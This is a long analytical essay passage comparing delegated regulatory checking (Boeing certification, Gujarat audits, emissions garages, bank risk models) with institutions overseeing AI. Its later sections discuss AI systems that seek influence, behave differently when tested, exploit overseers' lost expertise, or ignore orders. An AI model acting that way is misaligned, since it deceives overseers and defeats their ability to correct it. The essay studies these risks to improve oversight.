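Neither set of reforms made thorough checking cheap. The Interior Department wanted to avoid the cost of running two bureaus. In June 2026 the FAA proposed to make certifying large aircraft faster and less expensive by writing its most common exemptions and special conditions into its general rules. According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, many of the changes concern matters such as exit lighting, medical stretchers and fire protection in lavatories. The FAA expects the changes to maintain or improve safety, and settling familiar questions once could leave its engineers more time for unfamiliar ones. The risk is that a new design looks familiar when it isn't, as MCAS did in Boeing's description.

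The proposal would help Boeing. Shepardson (2026) reports in *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications* that it could also benefit Airbus, Embraer and Bombardier, and that it would bring American rules closer to European ones.

Expertise is also still scarce. View from the Wing estimates that the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing at least 40,000 engineers, and argues that the government would have to build "a second Boeing" to redo the company's work. The FAA gave a similar reason for returning the certificates, which was that its inspectors could spend more time on the production line. That may well be a better use of their time, given what the final inspection missed in 2023. But the agency had given itself until September 2027 to improve the system inspectors use to plan and manage audits, and until March 2028 to train them on it. So it returned the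 final check to Boeing before it was due to finish strengthening the oversight meant to replace that check.

The demand for speed has, if anything, grown. Congress has ordered 30 new lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming decades. The Marine Minerals Administration published a proposed notice for leasing seabed minerals within a week of its creation (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*). In aviation, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for faster certification in the autumn of 2026, citing long approval times and foreign competition (Ryan 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*).

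Some of this demand concerns new kinds of aircraft. A bipartisan bill would require the FAA to publish expected timelines and guidance on delegation for advanced air mobility, which includes electric aircraft that take off vertically. A Senate committee approved it on 22 July 2026, two days after Boeing regained its certificate powers, according to Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*. Manufacturers have a reasonable complaint, because the FAA had not approved the design of any such aircraft by the end of 2025. The guidance could limit delegation as well as expand it, but the FAA had originally planned to keep novel designs like these under its direct control.

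## Field experiments and statistical studies of inspectors and self-reported risk

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that researchers ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial included the kind of re-inspection missing from the FAA's account of its comparison with Boeing. It started with ordinary factories rather than accidents and randomly selected which ones came under new rules, so it gives much stronger evidence about cause and effect than the accident investigations do.

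### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's inspections were not enough and required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, measure air and water pollution, and send their report to the plant and the board.

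Under the scheme's formal safeguards, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off firms that filed false reports. Rotation is meant to prevent collusion between inspectors and the companies they inspect, but it did not keep these auditors honest, presumably because the next audit firm wanted the plant's business as much as the last one had.

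Many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported, because plants paid them too little for the work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Plants that continued under the old system paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. The board believed the reports were inaccurate and barely reviewed them.

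The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For a random half of them, four things changed:

- The researchers picked an audit firm at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to back-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
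- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

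Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit. The back-check readings did not bunch below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They should have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if capture had led the board to set the limit where most plants could meet it. Duflo and colleagues considered both as other explanations for the bunching.

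Under the old system, 56% of the back-check readings across all pollutants were within the limit, but the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. If they rarely reported compliant readings as violations, they reported about two-thirds of the violations as compliant.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Around three in ten plants in each group filed no report, and some of the dirtiest may have been among them. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this, the reduction was still 19 points. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. For airborne particles, auditors placed 39% of plants just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

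Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from changing firms' incentives to report truthfully, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system strongly influenced this estimate. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

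The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times, so an honest report carried little risk for a plant slightly over the limit.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. The researchers had only 473 plants, too few to test each change separately. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect. But it began for all the reformed plants at once, so something else could have changed at the same time.

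The changes probably depended on each other to work. Without back-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher pay and still filed false readings. If plants had continued to choose their auditors, auditors would still have had a reason to be known as lenient. Back-checks on a fifth of the readings are a serious threat to an auditor who cheats often. If an auditor had filed false readings from ten separate visits, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one visit being checked would have been nearly 90%.

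Duflo and colleagues put the cost at around $1,300 per plant and very tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300. They warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors.

The trial is less informative about failures like the one at Boeing. Auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure the pollution but often chose not to. The back-checks worked because someone else could repeat the reading with the same equipment. But repeating Boeing's analysis of MCAS with the same four-second assumption would only have produced the same conclusion.

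But the conflict of interest itself is very common. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor. They quote a former Indian environment minister on the country's environmental impact assessments: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report."

### Car owners who want a pass

New York State licenses private garages to test cars for excess emissions and fixes the price of the test. A garage therefore cannot attract customers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. A garage that lost a customer also lost their repair work, which was worth far more than the test.

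Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for the make, model, age and mileage of each car and for the area and year. Each additional rival was associated with a 0.089 percentage point rise in the pass rate. Only 7% of tests ended in failure, so this rise is equivalent to about one failure in 80 becoming a pass. Bennett and colleagues calculate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a rival nearby.

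The main difficulty is that garages were not randomly assigned to locations. Busy areas may have both more garages and better-maintained cars. Bennett and colleagues accept that their results do not definitively prove competition caused the leniency, but offer several further comparisons.

The most useful comparison is between older and newer cars, because the rules made cheating easier on the older ones. A car's computer stores a code when it detects an emissions fault, and a mechanic can erase the code before the test. Erasing it also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has completed its own checks, and they stay unset until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars. An additional competing inspection station raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage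 points and made almost no difference to the newer ones.

This fits cheating well, but the comparison is between all the older cars and all the newer ones. Older cars generally fail more often, so local differences in maintenance might also affect them more. Comparing only the 2000 and 2001 models would have isolated the effect of cheating better.

Another test used garages that inspect only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force or a university. These garages have no customers to lose, so rivals should not affect their pass rate. But it was about 0.8 points lower for each additional garage nearby. Competition for customers can't explain that, so fleets in areas with many garages probably differ from those elsewhere in ways that the adjustments missed. The same could be true of ordinary cars.

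New garages responded to rivals three or four times as strongly as established ones, although new garages without rivals were stricter than average. Forty percent of new garages stopped testing within a year. A market could therefore become more lenient even if no garage changed its behaviour, because strict garages would lose customers and close more often. The state would then have lenient inspectors even though no official had chosen them for their leniency.

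Bribery seems to have played little part. Garages paid their inspectors almost entirely by the hour, and undercover operations had found relatively few bribes to individual inspectors. But erasing a fault code to pass a polluting car is deliberate fraud, so drift explains only part of the case.

Tighter standards do not necessarily remove the problem. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder report that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. They also found that the number of results dropped sharply at the legal threshold, much as it did in Gujarat.

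### Who pays for a bond rating

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and regulators in many countries rely on its ratings. Investors once paid the agencies for these ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors still paid S&P but issuers already paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. After issuers began to pay S&P too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower credit quality.

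Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings. But the evidence comes from a single switch by one agency, and S&P might have changed its methods around the same time. Agreement with Moody's also doesn't show that S&P's new ratings were worse, since the earlier ones could have been too harsh. These explanations are less likely because ratings rose mainly for bonds with the strongest conflict of interest, though a change in methods might also show most in low-quality bonds.

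Competition may also push ratings up. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

Having investors pay for ratings again would not necessarily make the ratings neutral. Some investors want high-yielding bonds but must hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study whose participants tilted their ratings to suit the paying investor's position, but did so less when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

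Fazeli's paper is a draft about one agency, and participants in the other study may not have behaved as they would in a real market. Both results still make sense, because a payer who is independent of the company being checked can also have an interest in the outcome of the check.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Under the international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold to cover possible losses on the loan.

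Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, concluded that German banks systematically underreported risk under this system, especially where they had more to gain. Their method relied on the system's gradual introduction. A bank needed supervisors' approval to use a model for each group of loans, so for several years it had some loans under the new system and others under the old one. It estimated the risk of default for both, but the estimates affected its capital requirements only under the new system.

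Suppose two banks lend to the same company, and only one has moved its loan to the new system. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default in the coming year, so their estimates should be similar on average. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates under the new system were 22 to 29% lower. For a typical loan, the bank therefore needed 12.5 to 17.5% less capital. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates.

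Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have increased the capital required for loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76%. This figure is rough, because even an honest forecast of defaults can be wrong in a bad year. But the banks kept underestimating defaults through a downturn and a recovery, until the data ended in 2012, and their estimates under the old system did not show the same bias.

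The main threat to the inference is that supervisors did not choose at random which groups of loans to approve first. They often waited until a bank had more data. Comparing loans to the same company removes differences between borrowers, and Behn and colleagues also adjusted for differences between banks in each year. The models approved early may still have shared some weakness unrelated to the banks' incentives. But risk estimates tended to be lower at banks short of capital, even for the same company in the same year, which counts against that explanation.

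It is hard to say how deliberate the underreporting was. Banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, which suggests they recognised the risk when setting prices. But their risk estimates for existing customers did not fall significantly when those customers' loans moved to the new system. If staff had simply edited the numbers, the estimates probably would have fallen.

The underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular result. A bank might, for example, fix a model that overstated risk faster than one that understated it. Each correction would be defensible, but together they would make the estimates drift downward, consistently favouring the bank as delegate.

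This case is the closest in this section to the certification of the 737 MAX. The supervisors approved every model, so they kept formal authority. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and a supervisor could not easily tell a reasonable adjustment from one that merely suited the bank. The gap between required capital and actual losses was larger when the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

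The reform also had a perverse effect on competition. Only the largest banks could afford the complicated models, and those that adopted them increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not.

### Where self-checking has worked

Companies don't always cheat when they check themselves. New York garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles passed them about 4 percentage points less often than ordinary garages passed customers' cars, after Bennett and colleagues adjusted for the vehicles' characteristics. Some fleet vehicles get heavier use, so this doesn't prove that the garages were stricter. But an organisation that must repair its own vehicles anyway has less to gain from a false pass than a garage that hopes to keep a customer.

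Broader evidence comes from American industrial sites subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which sites kept a promise to find and correct their own violations, since such a promise could easily be for show. Sites were more likely to keep it when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the sites had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions.

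The sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. In an earlier study, summarised in strategy+business's *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, they found that self-policing could help firms with good records but was unlikely to help those with a history of violations.

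These comparisons cannot establish that self-policing caused the better results. Sites chose whether to take part, and well-run ones may have been more willing to volunteer. Compliance is also hard to measure, because an agency that inspects a trusted site less often will find fewer violations there. Whatever its cause, the difference between good and poor compliers still helps a regulator identify where delegation is riskier.

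*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the best-known account of an industry inspecting itself successfully. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which included staff from other companies, inspected each plant and reported their criticisms to the plant's managers. The institute also told chief executives how their plants compared with others, so a poor performer faced embarrassment in front of its peers.

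The inspectors came from the industry, but the industry had a strong reason to want strict inspections. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every nuclear plant, which is why Rees called the companies hostages of each other. A garage in New York has no comparable reason to care whether a nearby garage passes dirty cars.

But peer pressure was not always enough. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner much harder, and the company's senior management changed. Rees concludes that the institute's influence depended partly on the commission having powers that the institute lacked.

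Rees studied one industry closely and had no comparison group. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the companies gained experience, so his account cannot show how much safer the institute made the plants. It is still useful for showing how insiders can be demanding inspectors when a failure would hurt them too.

### Payment, repeated checks and the power to punish

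The strict and lenient checkers differ most clearly in what they gain from approval. Independence can be a misleading guide to strictness. Gujarat's auditors falsified readings even though they were separate firms, and the nuclear inspectors had good reason to be critical even though they came from the industry they inspected. The Gujarat evidence suggests that changing who assigns and pays Boeing's representatives could make their reports more candid, but this alone would not help them or the FAA recognise an unfamiliar hazard.

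How often tests are independently repeated also matters. In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits, including at least one at every garage, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But the garages were doing about 7 million tests a year, or roughly 1,000 for every audit. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated one reading in five. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because an audit can cover more than one test, but a garage that occasionally passed a dirty car was much less likely to be caught than someone who misreported a reading in Gujarat.

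Punishment does little without reliable information. Gujarat's board was willing to punish: in the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of the plants at least once. But it had learned to ignore the audits. The back-checks gave auditors a reason to tell the truth, and the dirtiest plants had reason to respond because of the board's record of harsh penalties.

The right way to repeat a check depends on what the delegate is checking. A second reading can expose a false pollution report within days, but no equivalent measurement can verify a bank's estimate of default risk when the bank makes it. A supervisor must instead compare many estimates with later defaults, or compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Behn and colleagues did both using records from Germany's central bank, so officials already had the information needed to question the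 banks' models.

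## The argument from delegated oversight to reliance on AI judgment

German supervisors approved every model that banks used to estimate their own risk, but they could hardly judge thousands of parameters. An institution that relies on AI judgment could end up in the same position. The argument that it will has five steps:

1. The institution handles too many decisions for its staff to check each one.
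2. The AI system has more relevant information than the staff, or can process more of it.
3. As the system builds up a good record, staff examine its work less often and less closely.
4. Staff who no longer do the work lose the skill to check it, and the institution stops training others who could.
5. An error in the system, or a change in what it effectively aims at, then goes unnoticed.

If all five hold, the system has real authority and the institution has only formal authority, although nobody planned it.

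The first two steps are easy to accept, since they are usually the reason an institution buys such a system. Hadfield and Clark (2026) point out in *Regulatory Markets* that AI systems are valuable because they can solve problems that people can't. People who can't match a system's reasoning may also change their own reasoning in response to its recommendations.

The third step, which follows from Aghion and Tirole's model, is that better AI systems make it more reasonable for overseers to pay less attention, but increase the loss when that is a mistake. In the earlier example, an overseer whose delegate was right for her 90% of the time, and knew the facts 90% of the time, did best to investigate with probability 0.19. If both figures rise to 99%, the best probability falls to 0.02, and the delegate decides 97% of the time. If the match between their interests then slips to 50% without her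 noticing, she loses about twice as much by failing to adjust as she would have after the same slip in the earlier example.

The aviation and drilling cases give the fourth step little support. The FAA examined the redesigned MCAS closely once it decided to, so it had not lost the skill, and MMS inspectors may never have had the skill to judge a deepwater well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this loss of skill could happen with AI. Once people expect machines to take over a task, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in learning it, even before the machines can do it. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with argument rather than measurement.

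The fifth step doesn't follow automatically from the others, because people outside the institution may notice what its staff miss. For example, a claimant may well complain if a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, but probably won't if it wrongly approves one. The argument is therefore strongest for errors that hurt nobody in particular, or that do harm only rarely or years later.

### When developers assess their own systems

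A developer that assesses its own AI system has much the same conflict of interest as Boeing had, so the evidence from aviation, pollution audits and bank models applies fairly directly. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticizes AI companies for deciding what counts as passing for their own models, whereas Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly. This is right about formal authority, but after MCAS there is little reason to think an official's signature on a developer's own assessment would add much.

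Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) uses the 737 MAX as a warning. It proposes that governments set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license several private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes. Both authors had ties to OpenAI at the time, and Clark now works at Anthropic, so the idea comes partly from people at companies it would regulate.

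They conclude from the MAX that pressure to hand regulatory work to industry is intense even where lives are at stake, and that the government must pay for proper supervision of whoever does the work. They cite an inspector general's finding that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing manufacturing work on the agency's behalf but reviewed the work of only nine in a year. An independent safety firm, they suggest, would have had reason to look for faults in MCAS and to check that pilots could be trained to handle it, and would not have taken orders from a manager who wanted quick approval.

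The Gujarat trial is a reason to doubt such schemes, because separate firms falsified readings for the plants that chose and paid them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection and recommends compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would have a strong reason to be careful because their own money would be at risk, but pricing a rare disaster requires much of the knowledge that regulators lack.

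Clark and Hadfield accept that private regulators might help AI companies cheat, but they argue that a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies. They also concede that if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, there may not be enough business to keep several regulators competing.

Clark and Hadfield's more hopeful example is a programme in which five countries accept a single private audit of a medical device manufacturer, though they thought it too early to judge the programme. Officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors' work. This check is weaker than Gujarat's back-checks, because an auditor who can see an official in the room has a strong reason to be thorough that day.

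In the 2026 version of the proposal, Hadfield and Clark add that companies certifying their own complex systems may commit crimes, as the Boeing case revealed. They also think regulators will almost certainly need AI to regulate AI. A government could then end up relying on an AI system instead of a developer's word, and that system might come from the same developer. Futurium's opinion piece *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* alleges that AI companies already supply the models inside the tools that monitor their own systems. An opinion piece is weak evidence of how common the practice is, but the conflict of interest would be obvious.

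### When the checker is a machine

An institution that uses an AI system as its own checker may not be dealing with a regulated party, but it could still lose control through its choice of what to measure, according to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argues that machine learning is good at goals that people can easily measure over short periods, because it can try many strategies and keep those that score well. A police force could use it to reduce reported crime, but preventing crime is harder to measure, and discouraging people from complaining also lowers the reported figure.

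He expects people to notice such problems for a while and improve the measures. As the systems become more complicated, though, improving them will itself take trial and error, guided by yet another measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the short term, he says, the process would not look very different from corporate lobbying or from ordinary conflicts between people and those who act for them.

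A benefits office that judges its screening model by how few claimants appeal will come to prefer a model whose decisions people do not contest, whether because the decisions are correct or because nobody can work out how to challenge them. Christiano's scenario describes only what might happen if researchers fail to build systems that try to do what people intend, and he presents it in an informal essay without data.

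Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems supply most of the revenue and do most of the work, they argue, governments will have less reason to care what citizens want, as has happened in some states that depend on oil revenue. This loss of influence "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme" and could occur even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

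Kulveit and colleagues go beyond delegated oversight when they imagine a government that might fully understand the problem but have little incentive to fix it. The FAA misjudged MCAS because it lacked information. Boeing and Macondo are therefore poor evidence for this part of their argument. Both arguments apply when officials need to review AI decisions that are too complex for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that such a review may depend on still more AI.

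Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, which could slow or reverse the process. This is a fair criticism of any account in which people lose control without resisting. The reforms after the MAX crashes and the Macondo blowout were resistance of this kind, but they came only after people had died, and the government later undid some of them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even people who notice the loss of control may be unable to coordinate, because companies that profit from AI will use their wealth to influence politics and culture.

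### How an AI checker differs from a company engineer

An AI system has no salary or career to protect, so nobody can put it under the kind of pressure that Boeing's representatives reported. For the same reason, the institution cannot motivate it with pay for accuracy, which probably helped in Gujarat. The institution would have to change the system's training or replace it.

The machine's biggest advantage is in testing. An institution can give it the same case twice with only the company's name changed, or slip in thousands of cases with known answers. If the system gets 3,000 such cases right, the 3/n rule puts its error rate on similar cases below 0.1%. At the FAA's pace of 28 final aircraft inspections a month, collecting 3,000 results would take about nine years. Lower testing costs should also make an overseer investigate more often. In the example with both figures at 99%, cutting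 the cost of investigation to a tenth raises the best probability of investigating from 0.02 to 0.20.

These tests cover only the faults somebody thought to include. Nobody at the FAA would have written a test for a function that Boeing had described as a minor addition to an existing system.

Copying a system also copies its mistakes. If one inspector in 100 overlooks a certain defect, a second inspector will almost certainly catch it when the first does not, but if an AI model overlooks the defect, a second copy of the model will too. People with the same training also share errors, but rarely to the same extent.

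Because the copies are identical, someone with independent knowledge who examines a few relevant cases will find a blind spot they all share, and one correction can fix every copy. Finding one careless inspector among 100 takes far more sampling. Identical copies are therefore a danger mainly to an institution that has no other way to judge their answers.

Speed makes sampling harder. If a system decides 10,000 cases a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it makes ten mistakes a day. Staff who re-examine 1% of its decisions, and always spot a mistake when they see one, will find one every ten days on average. By then the system will have made about 100, but the one they find may look like an isolated slip.

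An institution may find it hard to replace an AI system, even if in principle it could do so overnight. Clark and Hadfield explain why, using the example of credit rating agencies. After the agencies' failures before the 2008 crisis, governments found it very difficult to rely on them less, because so many financial rules referred to their ratings. The threat to withdraw an agency's approved status was therefore not credible. An AI system could become equally hard to drop once an office has built its forms, deadlines and staffing around it.

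A machine also has no colleagues who might blow the whistle. Much of what the public knows about the FAA and Boeing came from people such as Curtis Ewbank, and an engineer may learn of a hazard by chance in a conversation no inspector would think to ask about. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about police and soldiers, who can refuse an order. People do not always report their concerns to the regulator, though, and some of Boeing's representatives raised theirs only inside the company. An institution could partly make up for the lack of whistleblowers by recording everything an AI system does, which no company does with its engineers' conversations. Somebody would still have to read the records, and in the case of the MAX, investigators read them only after the crashes.

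### Whether an AI checker can have an interest

In every field study of lenient checking, somebody gained from the leniency. An AI system that screens benefit claims gains nothing from a wrong answer, so one might expect it to wrongly approve some claims and wrongly deny others at random. Such errors would make the institution's decisions less accurate, but they wouldn't resemble capture.

However, the process that produces a system can bias its errors even if the system has no goals. Developers often train models to give answers that people rate highly. If the raters prefer agreeable answers, training will favour a model that finds fault less often than it should. The market can have the same effect, as it may have had on New York's garages. A software firm that wants to release its product may keep an AI code reviewer that raises few objections and drop one that causes delays.

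The direction of the bias depends on who rates or buys the system. A benefits office under pressure to save money might prefer a model that refuses too many claims. But if the buyer suffers from the mistakes, as an insurer does when it pays fraudulent claims, the market may reward accuracy. So training and sales can bias a system's judgment as an interest of its own would, but only where the people who rate or buy it prefer a particular answer to the correct one.

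This makes drift harder to diagnose. When errors consistently favour one party, an investigator would normally suspect that the party was involved. With an AI checker, the same pattern could result from thousands of ratings and purchases by people who each chose the system they liked better. It would look like capture, but it wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent.

### Where drift ends and deception begins

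If an AI system deliberately misleads its overseers, it is a conspirator, and an account of how control passes without one no longer fits. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI risks, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent. Christiano also describes this kind of drift, but the second half of his essay concerns systems that seek influence for themselves.

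He reasons that training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well in order to get it. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many goals could lead a system to seek influence, which makes such systems more likely. But training changes systems gradually, so an early version might try to gain influence too clumsily to score well. Training might then steer it towards the intended goal. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

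Christiano also warns that there is no "clean line" between a system whose measure of success has broken down and one that has stopped pursuing the measure at all. Even if a system behaves differently when observed, that does not show which of the two it is. Clark and Hadfield recall vehicle manufacturers whose software could detect when a car was undergoing an emissions test and adjusted its performance to pass. The software had no aims of its own, and the people who commissioned it were the deceivers. An AI system might behave differently in tests because its developer wanted that, because training happened to reward good behaviour only in test-like situations, or because it had hidden goals.

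The three explanations call for different remedies, but all weaken the evidence from a clean test record. The 3/n rule assumes that a system fails about as often in tests as in use. If it fails only when nobody is checking, 3,000 perfect test results put no limit on how often it fails in use.

Drift can also precede deception and make it easier. Boeing's two technical pilots could mislead the FAA's training specialists about MCAS partly because the specialists had no independent knowledge of it. An institution that has let its own expertise lapse would be in a similar position with a deceptive AI system. Christiano argues that suppressing influence-seeking systems requires understanding something that those systems don't. If people have to automate this work, the automated overseers are subject to the same pressures.

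### Telling trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones

An institution might hope to use trustworthy AI systems to guard against untrustworthy ones. The legal power to switch off any system is useful only if the institution knows which ones to switch off. Suppose it runs ten systems, one of which is untrustworthy. A test flags the bad system 90% of the time and each good one 5% of the time, so about two-thirds of the flags will be correct. If the bad system learns to pass the test as often as the good ones do, only one flag in ten will be correct, which is no better than picking a system at random.

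Asking the trustworthy systems to identify the bad one doesn't help unless the institution already knows which systems are trustworthy. Rewarding good conduct with more responsibility can backfire too. As Christiano points out, if systems that seem nice get more influence, seeming nice becomes the best way for a bad system to gain it. At the extreme, he imagines military leaders who still have legal authority but find that their automated forces ignore their orders.

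An institution that cannot tell its good AI systems from its bad ones can still refuse them all until someone produces evidence it can verify. The FAA did something like this in March 2019 when it grounded every 737 MAX. But refusing everything means giving up the good systems too, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps. While the MAX was grounded, airlines could at least fly other aircraft. An office has no such substitute once it has dismissed the people who used to do the work, so it needs to keep enough of them to be able to refuse in practice.

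## Experiments on people and AI systems that check AI output

An office that keeps staff to oversee its AI system still depends on them to notice when the system is wrong. Researchers can test whether people notice errors by deliberately giving them bad advice. Other experiments test whether people lose a skill once a machine helps them with it, and whether one AI system can reliably check another.

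### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Users either overlook a problem because the system did not flag it or act on the system's wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews aviation studies that found both errors. Parasuraman and Manzey surveyed the older research in 2010 and concluded that experts were susceptible as well as beginners, and that training did not reliably prevent the bias.

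The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer.

Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when given wrong suggestions, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

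These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so part of the gap may come from the good advice helping. A real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would be a poor one. A better product would mislead radiologists less often, but they would have more reason to trust it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measures the harm more fairly by comparing each expert's final judgment with their own first opinion. Pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure made the experts' estimates less accurate, but it did not make switches from right to wrong more frequent.

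The 38 bad changes are 7% of all assessments. That percentage understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because only initially correct answers could become wrong.

People also ignore good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and West Point cadets were less susceptible. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. Rejecting correct advice is a harmful mistake for an institution, but it leaves control with its staff. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, which would matter most for a hazard like MCAS.

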